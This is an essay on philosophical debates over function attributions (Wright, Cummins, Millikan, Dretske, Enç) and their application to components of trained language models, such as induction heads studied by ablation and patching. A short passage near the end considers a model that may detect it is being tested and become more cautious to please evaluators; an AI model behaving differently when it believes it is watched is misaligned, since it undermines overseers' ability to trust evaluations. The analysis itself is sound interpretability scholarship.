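# Indeterminacy in function attributions: why a component of a trained network can have several correct functional descriptions

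## What a function claim says, and what the parts of a network are

The function of the heart is to pump blood. The function of an induction head, a small part of many language models, is to continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Sentences like these, called function attributions, state what a part is for or what it contributes to the system that contains it. Biologists, engineers, and researchers who study the internal workings of trained neural networks all rely on them. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over what makes such a sentence true, and some doubt that every part has one function rather than another. Berent Enç argued in 2002 that detection systems have no unique function. That claim was about minds and biological detectors, and applying it to trained networks is a later step that Enç did not take.

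To attribute a function to something is to single out one of its effects. Hearts move blood and also make a thumping noise, but biologists do not count the noise as something hearts are for. For this reason Carl Hempel, whose 1959 essay helped to open the modern debate, refused to treat "function" as a synonym for "effect", as Robert Cummins recounts in *Functional Analysis* (1975). An induction head also has many effects. It uses memory and electricity, shifts the probabilities of thousands of words at once, and pushes the model towards a wrong guess when a pattern in the text breaks off. Calling one effect the function often also sets a standard, by which a heart is defective if it cannot pump but not if it pumps well in silence.

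### Two accounts of function

Larry Wright proposed in 1973, and again in 1976, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his definition: Z is X's function exactly when X's presence results in Z and "X is there because it does (results in) Z". Wright wanted this to cover artefacts as well as organs, but it turned out too loose. If a man grips a pole and a current running through him prevents him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, so by this definition its function is to conduct electricity. Wright later conceded the case and added that the effect has to be a virtue of some kind, which for organs means an adaptive one.

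Other philosophers made the "because" more precise by naming the process behind it. Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines the proper function of a part of an organism O as whatever parts of that type did to "contribute to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors" (roughly, their success in passing on genes), provided that this effect caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces the part. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defends a broader account, in which an item has the function F, roughly, if it is a copy of earlier items that performed F and exists because they did. On her account, words, customs and screwdrivers have functions in the same sense as kidneys. Philosophers call this family of views the selected-effect account, or the etiological account, from "etiology", meaning causal history. Whether training a network counts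 as selection in the required sense is a further question.

Cummins thought that all this answered the wrong question. He argued that what hearts do is causally irrelevant to why vertebrates have them, because mutation and inheritance put a structure into an organism regardless of what it does. On his view, a function statement helps explain how a larger system does something. His model is the assembly line. We explain how a factory can produce cars by breaking the task into simpler tasks that individual workers or machines can do, and showing how those tasks fit together. A worker's function is whichever of their abilities we cite in the explanation.

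The resulting definition makes a part's function relative to an analysis. Let *s* be the containing system, ψ the capacity of *s* that someone wants to explain, and *A* an analysis of how *s* comes to have that capacity. Relative to *A*, the function of part *x* in *s* is to φ if and only if *x* can φ in *s* and *A* adequately accounts for the capacity to ψ partly by appealing to *x*'s capacity to φ. The function may therefore change if the capacity or the analysis changes. Philosophers now call a function in this sense a causal-role function.

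Both accounts count pumping as a function of the heart, but they differ over the noise it makes. On the selected-effect account, pumping is a function because ancestral hearts that moved blood helped their owners leave descendants, while the noise is only a by-product. Cummins's account doesn't depend on selection history, and he raises an awkward case for it himself. Every part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, the sounds combine into a general circulatory noise, and the heart's ability to beat at various rates explains why the noise can have various tempos. This raises the question of whether making noise is also a function of the heart.

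Cummins's answer is a matter of degree. An analysis has explanatory interest to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain, that they differ from it in kind, and that their organisation is complex. Explaining a throbbing noise by a throbbing part does poorly on all three criteria, so talk of functions is strained there. Cummins draws no sharp line, however, and writes that "This may be philosophically disappointing, but there is no help for it." He also allows that if some psychological disposition depended on the sound of one's own heartbeat, nobody would find it odd to say that the heart functions as a noise-maker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes a similar worry about a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve, and notes that some readers find Cummins's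 standard of explanatory interest too vague to settle such cases. Millikan grants that clouds function as rain-producers in the water cycle, but says they have no purpose. In her view, Cummins has defined "functions as" but not "is for".

The other difference concerns a heart too diseased to pump. On the selected-effect account, it still has the function of pumping, because it belongs to a type whose earlier members selection favoured for pumping. It is malfunctioning, which means that it has a function it cannot perform. Wright's original formula has trouble with this case, since its first clause requires the effect to be a result of the thing's being there, and a heart that pumps nothing has no such result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that later theorists dropped the clause. Cummins, by contrast, requires that a part be capable of performing its function, so on his account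 the diseased heart does not have the function of pumping.

Among defenders of causal roles, Cummins accepts the consequence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Paul Davies goes further, holding that natural traits never malfunction and that people merely expect a part to work because similar-looking parts do. Ron Amundson and George Lauder point out that anatomists can identify a malformed heart as a heart from its structure and ancestry, without mentioning what it does. That seems right, but it only shows that the organ is a heart. A causal-role theorist can say that the heart is failing only by adding a standard that the definition of function does not supply, such as what hearts usually do or what somebody wants from them. Millikan doubts that what a part usually does can be the standard, because mating displays are for attracting a mate even though most of them may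 fail to attract one.

Neither account has to replace the other. Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that evolutionary biologists and physiologists use different notions of function, each suited to what they want to explain. But the two notions can disagree about whether something has a function. Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that comes into being by accident. The thing in its chest pumps blood as a heart does. On her account it has no function, because it has no history, while on Cummins's it has the same function as any other heart.

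### How a network is built and trained

A neural network is a long calculation that contains many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they then stay the same for every input. The numbers the calculation produces along the way are called *activations*, and they differ from one input to the next. In a language model, the input is a text, which the software splits into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next.

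The calculation runs in layers, each working on what the layers before it produced. The simplest unit is a neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing any negative total with zero. Most language models are transformers, a design whose layers also contain attention heads. A transformer keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers at every token position, and the heads and neurons add their contributions to those numbers. The list can be pictured as an arrow in an activation space, which has one dimension per entry, and researchers often speak of directions in that space.

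An *attention head* moves information from one position to another. For the token at position *i*, it calculates a share $a_{ij}$ for each position *j* up to and including *i*, and these shares add up to one. It also computes a vector $v_j$ from the list at each position *j*, then adds the mixture $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ to position *i*. The shares are usually called "attention weights", which is unfortunate because they are activations and change with every input.

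Training begins with random weights. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and a number called the *loss* measures how bad the prediction was. The standard choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. *Gradient descent* works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

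$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *L* is the loss and η sets the size of the step. Engineers repeat this step over an enormous amount of text, and no one assigns jobs to particular heads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability: "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining and altering its internal parts.

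Induction heads are among the parts that researchers discovered only by examining trained networks. As *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes it, when a token A that was earlier followed by B appears again, the induction head attends to the position just after the earlier A and copies the B there, which raises the probability of B as the next token. This takes two heads in succession. One in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, and the induction head uses that information to find the position that follows an A. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe in *Mechanistic?* that this covers only part of the route from input to output. A full account would also have to explain how the model identifies the text as a repeating pattern, and what happens between the copying and the final prediction.

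A *circuit* is a larger piece of that route, a group of components that together nearly reproduce the whole model's performance on a narrow task. The standard example is the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Researchers identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. *HydraHead* (2026) summarises the circuit as 26 heads in seven functional classes.

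Researchers also look for *features*, which are directions or learned units in the activations to which they give a meaning such as "text in French". They need directions because single neurons are often polysemantic, or active for several unrelated things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use "feature" both for the thing inside the network (the vehicle) and for the property of the input that it stands for (the content), and they recommend keeping the two apart. Here, "feature" means the thing inside the network, and "component" means any part to which a function might be attributed, whether a neuron, a head, a direction or a group of these.

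Attention shares are a poor guide to which inputs matter, although they are easy to display and early researchers used them for this purpose. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) cites work in which the shares do not always correspond to the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore intervene on a component to find out what it does. In *ablation*, the researcher removes the component's contribution, or replaces it with another value such as its average, and records what changes in the output. A large change is evidence that the component matters to the task.

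An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. A person who loses one kidney still has clean blood because the other kidney can do the work. Cummins used this example to show that a part can have a function without being necessary for the result. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that networks also have spare parts, since systematic ablation of attention heads has revealed massive redundancy alongside specialisation.

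*Patching* is more selective. The researcher records a component's activation on one input and inserts it at the corresponding place while the model processes another. Suppose the model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to" and is about to answer "John". The researcher replaces a head's activation with the one recorded when John gives the drink instead. If the prediction moves towards "Mary", the activation carries something the choice of name depends on. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) explains that repeating this across components locates those that affect the output directly or indirectly.

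### Multiple functions, underdetermination and indeterminacy

Two researchers studying the same network may describe a component differently for several reasons. The mildest is that the component has *multiple functions*, as a hand both grips and signals. Cummins allows for this in his assembly line example. If the line makes several products, one worker's ability may be unused for the first product and essential for the second. Similarly, suppose a polysemantic neuron is active on French text and on computer code, and later layers use it in both cases. Researchers who ablate it on French text will report a different function from those who ablate it on code, and both reports will be correct.

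A function claim is *underdetermined* when the data so far fit two competing descriptions but a further test could separate them. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports an example in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. Ablating a set of five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to questions about adding and subtracting clock times by 1.875, which divides the probability by about 6.5. On other kinds of prompt, the log-probability fell by at most 0.486. For the leading head, restoring its normal activation over the prompt undid 82% of the damage. A natural reading is that this head carries the requested operation, "add" or "subtract", to the rest of the model. But it may instead carry general context about the prompt that the model needs to do well at everything that follows.

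The ablation and the repair fit either reading. To distinguish them, Quirke patched the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head carries the operation, the model should then give more probability to the answer that addition would give. The log-probability of that answer did rise, by 1.209, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control patch where both prompts asked for the same operation. The patch had moved broad context, which counts against the first reading for that head on those prompts. Quirke does not extend the result to components he did not test.

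In cases of *indeterminacy*, no experiment would help, because the facts themselves favour neither description. Suppose that chicks of some species crouch whenever a dark shape passes overhead. Their ancestors did the same, and crouching saved their lives when the shape was a hawk. The mechanism's function could be to respond to dark shapes or to respond to hawks. Even a complete record of every ancestral episode in which crouching made a difference would fit both attributions equally well, because each episode involved both a dark shape and a hawk. Yet the attributions conflict. If a chick crouches when a child's kite drifts over, the mechanism has done its job according to the first attribution and raised a false alarm according to the second. One could say that it has both functions, which would make this a case of multiple functions, but the same crouch would then be both a success and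 a failure, and we still wouldn't know whether the mechanism was working properly.

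## Enç's argument that a detector has no single function

The philosopher Fred Dretske faced the chicks' difficulty in 1986. He wanted to explain how a physical state can be about something, and be wrong about it, using only facts that natural science accepts. His answer belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories that use biological functions to explain what inner states represent. It works only if the function is definite enough to determine what would count as a mistake. Dretske saw that even the function of a bacterium's internal compass may not be that definite. Enç, who had helped Dretske and Dennis Stampe develop this style of theory at the University of Wisconsin, later rejected the assumption that such functions are definite.

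### Dretske's bacteria

Dretske begins with indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, given suitable background conditions, C is certain to hold whenever R occurs, or $P(C \mid R) = 1$. In a neighbourhood where only visitors press doorbells, a ringing bell indicates a visitor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Dretske's example that if people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them, and the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. Indication leaves no room for error, because if R occurs without C, R did not indicate C.

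Functions are supposed to explain how misrepresentation is possible. Feser (2010) illustrates this with a faulty doorbell. When it rings by itself, we still take the ring to mean that somebody has pushed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. People give the bell this function, but Dretske needed a function that doesn't come from people, and his candidate was one based on biological need.

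Some ocean bacteria that cannot live with much oxygen contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align the cell with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north also swims down, into sediment with little oxygen. Its ancestors survived by doing the same. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby so that the local field points up, the bacterium follows the field up into oxygen-rich water and dies.

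This looks like a natural mistake, one that doesn't depend on anybody's purposes. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, they have failed. They have also failed if their function is to indicate geomagnetic north, since the bar magnet has overpowered the earth's field. But if their function is to indicate *local* magnetic north, they have succeeded, because they pointed along the field that was there. The physical facts are the same in each case, since the bacterium dies and its magnets are intact, so whether something went wrong depends on which function we attribute to the magnets.

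Selection history doesn't settle the detector's function, because the bacterium's ancestors reached oxygen-poor water *by* following the local magnetic field, so whenever reaching the water helped them, following the field did too. Adding another sensor wouldn't settle it either. If the bacterium could also find the depths by their dim light, we could still describe what it detects in terms of nearby causes, as "local magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske tried to exclude such descriptions by requiring that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, but he later dropped this as a condition for having content.

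Real bacteria are more complicated than the example. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), northern magnetic bacteria in the laboratory respond to high oxygen levels by swimming north, so oxygen already affects their behavior. The same article describes a New England bacterium, nicknamed the barbell, that swims south instead. It might be a faulty north-seeker or have a working mechanism for reaching somewhere else. That question is probably only underdetermined, since finding out where barbells thrive would help answer it, whereas Dretske's question would remain open even if all such facts were known.

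The same problem arises in human perception, so denying that bacteria represent anything doesn't avoid it. When someone sees a chair across the room, light from the chair reaches the eye and causes a pattern of activity in the retina. A state that carries information about the chair also carries information about the light and the retinal pattern, yet the person sees the chair. A theory that cannot determine whether a bacterium's state represents oxygen or magnetic north has no obvious way to determine whether a person's state represents the chair or the light.

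### The frog and the fly

The most discussed case is the leopard frog, *Rana pipiens*. When a small dark object moves across its field of view, the frog enters an inner state, R, and shoots out its tongue. In the frog's natural surroundings, such objects are often flies. R might therefore represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving object.

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, shows why a simple form of teleosemantics admits all three. On this version, R represents whatever condition is supposed to hold when R occurs, meaning any condition whose holding in the past helps explain why the frog's ancestors and their visual system persisted. The presence of flies helps explain this. So does the presence of food, since flies would have been useless to frogs that couldn't digest them, and the presence of small dark moving things, since frogs caught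 flies by responding to those. The theory does exclude some candidates, such as airgun pellets, because although frogs snap at them, swallowing them never helped frogs leave more descendants.

The three surviving candidates agree about an ordinary fly and disagree about almost everything else:

| What passes the frog | R means "fly" | R means "food" | R means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
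| A healthy fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A poisonous fly | correct | error | correct |
| A small edible beetle | error | correct | correct |
| An airgun pellet | error | error | correct |

Karen Neander pointed out that an "in order to" relation links the candidates. The frog tracks small dark things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to get food. She calls the candidates near the sensory end low contents and those near the payoff high contents. Bergman adds Manolo Martínez's observation that choosing between them means choosing which of two quantities to maximise. Suppose R occurs 100 times, 99 of them with a small dark moving thing present, and 75 of those things are nourishing. R is correct 99 times on the low reading and only 75 times on the high reading. But on the high reading a correct R always comes with food within reach, while on the low reading it does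 so in only 75 of 99 cases, or about 76%. The low reading therefore makes R more reliable, the high reading makes a correct R more useful, and the simple theory gives no way to rank reliability against usefulness.

The scale of candidates extends below the small dark thing to the light reaching the eye and the pattern on the retina. It also extends above food to uninfected food eaten when no crow is nearby, because a meal doesn't benefit a frog that a crow then eats. Philosophers have proposed rules for picking one point on this scale, but they disagree about which point a good rule should pick. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* dates the indeterminacy objection to Jerry Fodor's work of 1990 and lists more than a dozen attempts to answer it, though Dretske had already described his bacteria by then.

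### What Enç claimed

Enç's chapter, *Indeterminacy of Function Attributions* (2002), appears in *Functions*, a collection edited by André Ariew, Robert Cummins and Mark Perlman. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Enç argues that teleosemantic theories falsely assume that a detection system performs a unique, determinate function. He concludes that functions are not determinate enough to supply the contents of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to. But he finds the same indeterminacy harmless when scientists ascribe content to sub-doxastic states, such as those in early visual processing, which carry information but are simpler than beliefs.

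The best guide to the reasoning behind the thesis is Winning's *Internal perspectivalism* (2020), which credits Enç with a series of arguments against etiological theories of function "along similar lines" to Winning's own. Winning's argument uses a population of mice whose main predator is a hawk that makes a distinctive sound. Over many generations, the mice's hearing becomes especially sensitive to the frequency band that dominates this sound, and they gain almost nothing from hearing anything else. Then a mutation makes some hawks nearly silent in that band, and a mouse fails to hear one of them coming.

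Whether the mouse's hearing has malfunctioned depends on the task for which selection favoured it. If the task was to detect hawks, or predators, it has malfunctioned. If the task was to detect predators that are noisy in that band, it hasn't. It also hasn't if the task was to detect sounds in general, since the mouse still hears other sounds well enough. All these descriptions fit the history. Winning calls this a generality problem because the verdict depends on how broadly one describes what happened. He thinks it is worse than ordinary imprecision, because an imprecise account gives roughly the right answer, while this one provides no way to tell whether an answer is even close. A philosopher can start with the verdict that seems right and then choose the description that gives it.

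The example of the mice is Winning's, and Enç may have used quite different cases in his arguments. He had already published *Function Attributions and Functional Explanation* (1979) and, with Fred Adams, *Functions and Goal Directedness* (1992). *Functions and Goal Directedness* asks how a function can explain anything if it isn't settled by what a system is disposed to do. On the selected-effect account, for example, a heart and the organ in Millikan's accidental double behave identically but differ in function, so the difference in function seems to have no effect. Enç and Adams answer that functions have no special causal mechanism, but matter because they give us a different way to classify the things we want to explain.

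The bacteria show what we lose by accepting this answer when a function is indeterminate. The same event, a cell swimming upwards along a magnetic field, counts as "failing to find oxygen-poor water" on one attribution and "successfully following the field" on another. If a function attribution only classifies the event, there is no hidden cause that could show which classification is correct. Enç and Adams did not draw this conclusion in their 1992 paper, but it fits well with the thesis Enç argued for in 2002.

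### The argument in steps

The argument below is a reconstruction. According to the review, steps 4 and 6 and the exemption in step 7 are Enç's. The supporting premises come from the wider debate.

1. On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on what its detector has the function of detecting.
2. The history that gives a detector its function fits several descriptions of what it detects, and in some possible cases these give conflicting verdicts.
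3. Nothing else in the theory favours one of the descriptions.
4. So a detector has no unique, determinate function.
5. The contents of beliefs and desires are fine enough to distinguish between such descriptions.
6. So functions do not determine the contents of beliefs and desires.
7. The content of a sub-doxastic state need not be that fine, so the indeterminacy does no harm there.

The opening premise describes Dretske's theory well, but other versions of teleosemantics start elsewhere. Millikan starts with the system that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system has fed frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed, so for her R represents frog food. This moves the difficulty from the detector to its user but doesn't remove it, as the infected fly and the crow show. David Papineau starts with desires. A desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing,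 and a belief's content is whatever must be true for the resulting action to satisfy the desire. But effects also come in chains. A person may want sex and not babies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, although babies may be what mattered to selection. Rejecting the first premise in Papineau's way therefore still requires choosing a link in the chain.

The claim that history fits several descriptions is the best supported of all, since the bacteria, the frog and the mice each illustrate it. Learning more about how a trait was selected does not single out one description, because it adds detail to both the low and the higher ones. Cummins argued, in the same volume as Enç, that selection never favoured birds with wings over birds without, only birds whose wings worked slightly better than others'. Similarly, selection among frogs presumably favoured small improvements, such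 as a quicker response to movement. That seems to support the low description, but the quicker response spread because it helped frogs catch more flies, which supports a higher one. The review of *Functions* makes the general point in reply to Cummins that one can describe a function at any distance "from the very immediate to the more ultimate".

Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, found a further indeterminacy in indication itself. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and birds learn to avoid them. Viceroys are harmless butterflies that look the same. In a bird that lives among monarchs only, the state that controls avoidance indicates monarchs. Where both are common, it indicates "monarch or viceroy". In a region where viceroys thin out gradually from plentiful at one end to absent at the other, there is no particular point at which the state begins to indicate monarchs alone. When a bird in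 the middle avoids a rare viceroy, no fact seems to settle whether it has made a mistake. In Dretske's theory, functions select from the things that a state indicates, so they can't be expected to resolve an indeterminacy about what those things are.

Most replies to this kind of argument target the third step, that nothing else in the theory breaks the tie. Neander, for instance, gives priority to the most mechanistic description, the one that describes how the trait achieves its further effects. Winning objects that this rule cannot settle the case of his mice, because "detecting predators" is a broader description of the same achievement as "detecting hawks", and neither is a means to the other. Any other proposed rule has to be assessed separately.

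Even without such a rule, a critic may object that step 4 confuses indeterminacy with multiple functions. The heart pumps blood and thereby supplies the tissues with oxygen, and both are among its functions. Perhaps the frog's detector likewise has the functions of detecting small dark things, flies and food. This is a reasonable view of the detector, but it accepts Enç's point that there is no *single* function to determine content. It also leaves the theory with a problem about belief. A heart can pump well yet fail to supply enough oxygen because the blood is short of it, and there is no paradox in that, but a belief that is correct on one attribution and mistaken on another hasn't yet been given a truth value.

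Twelve years before Enç's chapter, Stich had asked how fine-grained the contents of beliefs are. Dretske held that content must be specific enough to help explain behaviour, and Stich doubted that indication and function could make it so specific. He describes a rat that learns to press a bar when a light goes on, because a switch then connects the bar to a food dispenser. The rat's inner state indicates that the light is on, that the switch is closed, that pressing the bar will produce Rat Chow, that pressing it will produce food, and even that the power grid is working. Stich is happy to exclude the last of these, but of the others he writes, "I have no idea how to go about answering these questions."

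Another of his examples is Fido, a dog whose owner, Clyde, beats him when drunk. Clyde fumbles with the door lock when he is drunk, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement at the sound. Fido's state could have the function of indicating the sound, Clyde's drunkenness, Clyde's mood, or the beating that will follow if Fido stays upstairs. Both animals learned their responses, so the problem isn't limited to instincts like the frog's.

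In a person these differences would matter a great deal, because each belief combines with other beliefs and desires to produce different actions. Someone who believes that Clyde is drunk might hide his car keys, while someone who believes only that the lock is rattling might fetch some oil. Beliefs do tolerate some vagueness, as when somebody believes that a man is bald without having a particular number of hairs in mind, so step 5 shouldn't require perfect precision. It requires only that beliefs can differ as much as "fly" differs from "food", which is hard to deny.

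The inference to step 6 looks like the weakest part of the reconstruction. Even if every detector has an indeterminate function, it doesn't follow that beliefs are indeterminate too. Beliefs draw on many detectors and on one another, and these interactions might remove ambiguities that each detector has alone. Bergman defends a view of this sort, on which even simple teleosemantics yields determinate contents for states that take part in inference. But Burnston, in *Teleosemantics, Externalism and the Content of Theoretical Concepts*, argues that Millikan's theory leaves even the concepts of chemistry and physics indeterminate between two kinds of content, although these are among the concepts most deeply involved in inference. Enç's negative conclusion is therefore safest when restricted to the claim that the functions of detectors, taken by themselves, do not determine what anybody believes.

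### Why simpler states might be exempt

It's less obvious why sub-doxastic states should escape the indeterminacy. They are detectors, or parts of detectors, so it affects them first. Their exemption has to depend on how scientists use the contents of these states.

A belief can combine with almost any other belief or desire, whereas an early visual state has few regular causes and passes its results to a few later stages. For example, some cells respond to lines at a certain angle in one part of the visual field. A scientist can identify such a cell by what makes it fire and which cells receive its signals, and can then explain what the next stage does without deciding whether the cell represents an edge, a boundary between light and dark, or the outline of an object. These usually occur together in ordinary scenes, and the later stages treat them alike.

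Knoll's (2015) dissertation, *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, supports this defence of the exemption, though it is about content in general and not Enç's verdict. Knoll argues that one role of content is to let us sort mental states independently of their relations to one another and to the outside world. Content doesn't have this role in highly encapsulated processes, which are largely closed off from the rest of what the person knows. If we can identify the states in such a process by their place in it, ambiguous content need not undermine the explanation. But this defence may support too strong a conclusion. If content has so small a role there, one might conclude that sub-doxastic states need no content, and not just that their content can be ambiguous.

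Another defence comes from biology. Denis Walsh, also writing in *Functions*, draws on Ron Amundson and George Lauder's view that most biologists attribute functions to explain how a trait's effects contribute to the adaptively important activities of the larger system. Walsh argues that such explanations don't need determinate functions. A physiologist who says that the frog's visual system helps it to feed has given a real explanation, and she would gain nothing by insisting on "fly" over "food". Walsh's point is about functions in general, but it supports the exemption because scientists usually study sub-doxastic states to give explanations of this kind.

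The practice of perceptual science is the strongest evidence against a blanket exemption. Neander and Peter Schulte object to theories on which the frog represents food because, according to standard theories of vision, a visual system must represent the visible surfaces of things before it can represent hidden properties, such as being nutritious. Someone using those theories can't treat "food" and "small dark moving thing" as interchangeable. Illusions require a similar distinction. If a flat drawing makes an edge-sensitive cell fire, calling the response an error presupposes that the cell represents the edges of solid objects and not just lines. So the indeterminacy is harmless only when the competing descriptions make no difference to the explanation being given. This is probably true of much of early vision, but it has to be checked.

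The exemption also complicates any attempt to build beliefs out of simpler parts. Dretske suggested in 1986 that more sophisticated representations might be constructed from the sensory ones his theory covers. If Enç is right, those sensory representations have no determinate content, so whatever makes beliefs determinate must come from the way they are combined. Kim Sterelny's position fits Enç's view better. He applies his teleological theory only to innate representations, which he takes to be a small share of the total, and expects "appalling difficulties" for a teleological account of human beliefs and desires.

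### Edges and tests in a trained network

Enç did not apply his conclusion to trained networks. Applying it to them assumes, for now, that a network's parts can have functions of the relevant kind.

Suppose a researcher says of an image-recognition network, "this unit responds to edges". Taken literally, this is a claim about causes, which she can test by showing the network pictures and recording the unit's activation. The question of function arises only when she adds that the unit is *for* detecting edges. In the training photographs, sharp changes in brightness mostly coincided with the boundaries of objects, so the unit might be for detecting either. The two differ in the case of a stripe painted on a wall, which produces a sharp change in brightness but isn't the boundary of an object. But if the researcher only wants to explain how later layers recognise a dog, she can report that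 the unit also responds to the stripe and leave the choice open, because little in her explanation depends on it.

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activation space that is active on test prompts and inactive on ordinary conversations. The test prompts look like exam questions, describe invented situations, and ask for answers that have no real consequences. The direction's function might therefore be to detect exam-like wording, fiction, a lack of consequences, or tests of the model itself, so its activity on these prompts doesn't establish that the model believes it is being tested. Exam-like wording and testing can also occur separately. A user might paste in an old exam question to settle an argument at work, and an evaluator might disguise a test as an everyday request.

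Here the researchers can't leave the choice open, because the candidate functions differ on whether the model has this belief. A model can register exam-like wording without believing anything about its own situation. If Enç's negative conclusion applies here too, even a well-supported account of the direction's function won't establish by itself that the model believes it is being tested.

The model may still believe that it is being tested. Enç's thesis limits what functions can determine, but it doesn't address which systems have beliefs. Evidence for the belief would have to show how the state combines with other states. Suppose the model learns that its evaluators reward caution. If it believes that it is being tested and wants to do well, it should become more cautious even in a test that looks nothing like an exam, provided it has other evidence that it is being tested. If it becomes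 cautious only when the wording resembles an exam, the researchers have found a detector for a kind of text and don't need to mention belief.

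## Rules for picking one function, and how far they work

Enç's conclusion holds only if nothing makes one description of a detector's job the right one. Several philosophers have proposed rules for picking the right description, and the frog and the bacteria are the usual test cases. But a rule has to do more than produce a single answer. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* repeats Neander's remark that a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday would be perfectly determinate but still terrible.

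A rule also has to make two different choices. It has to pick a link in the causal chain of light and retinal activity that runs from a fly to the frog's inner state R, and it has to pick among the fly's properties, which include being small, dark, edible and free of poison. Some rules can make only one of these choices.

### Learning new routes to the same thing

Dretske's rule depends on how a creature's inner state is linked to the distant thing it responds to. If the creature has only a few fixed senses, we can always describe it as detecting one nearby cue or another. But if it can learn any number of new cues for the same distant thing, no fixed list covers what its inner state responds to, and the cues have only the distant thing in common.

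The bacteria in Dretske's example can't learn new cues, so this rule doesn't settle whether their magnets represent magnetic north or a lack of oxygen. It does little more to settle what R represents in the frog, but Bergman imagines a frog that could learn. This frog swallows some airgun pellets, dislikes them, and learns to ignore any dark speck that follows the pop of the gun. If R meant "small dark moving thing", learning would have made the frog worse at recognising such things, because some of them no longer trigger R. It makes more sense to say that R meant "fly" or "food" all along, and that the frog has become better at recognising them.

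Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that a creature has learned only a finite number of cues by the time it dies, so its state could simply mean that finished list. Dretske could reply that the cues it *might* have learned also count, but Loewer was unsure whether this would work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. With the right training, an animal can learn to respond to almost anything, so the reply requires us to know which of the possible cues are cues for the same thing, and that is very close to the question the rule was supposed to answer.

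Peter Schulte has suggested, as another solution, that learning may change what R means from one list of cues to another. Bergman mentions this suggestion but doesn't pursue it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte and Justin Garson still disagree about whether learning solves the problem. Even if it does, Dretske's rule leaves the choice of property open. A frog that learns to avoid pellets might be tracking flies, food or uninfected food.

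### What the user of a signal requires

Millikan's rule starts with whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. We look at past occasions when the signal's consumers did what kept their kind in existence. The signal represents whatever it had to correspond to for them to succeed in the usual way. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers only when there was danger nearby, so the splash means danger. The splash doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it has coincided with danger often enough to be worth heeding.

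In the bacteria, the user is the swimming machinery. It helped their ancestors only when it took them towards less oxygen, so the magnets represent the direction of less oxygen, and the bar magnet causes an error. In the frog, the user is the system that aims and shoots the tongue, and R represents food.

This deals fairly well with the choice of link, since light and retinal images don't feed frogs. A critic could reply that food is useless to a frog that can't see it, so light was also a condition of success. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* explains how Millikan's approach can answer this. We hold the signal fixed and ask what else explains the user's success. Once R has occurred, the light no longer helps to explain why the tongue brought back food.

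The choice of property is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the frog's motor system can be described as steering it towards food or towards small dark moving things, so naming the user just raises the same question about the user. Millikan relies on the conditions for success to answer it, but there are too many of these. Neander gives the example of a male hoverfly chasing females. His chases helped to spread his genes only if the female was fertile and survived long enough to lay eggs, and only if the offspring were fertile too. Taken literally, the rule implies that a male makes an error when he chases a female that a bat is about to eat.

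Millikan has replied that the signal's producer must also be able to detect the condition. Nothing that reaches the hoverfly's eye carries information about the bat, so the bat's absence can't be part of the content. Manolo Martínez answers that, in the relevant sense, producers generally can detect such specific conditions. That is plausible if detecting a condition only requires a signal that raises its probability, because a fertile female with a long life ahead of her is more likely to be present if any female is. If Millikan requires a stricter kind of detection, "food" may also be ruled out as the content of the frog's signal, since the frog's eye doesn't react to nutrition.

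David Papineau tries to narrow the rule by considering only what the user does on its own. The frog's tongue system catches flying insects and other organs digest them, so R means "flying insect". Bergman asks why R shouldn't mean "non-poisonous flying insect", given that the frog has no other system for avoiding poison.

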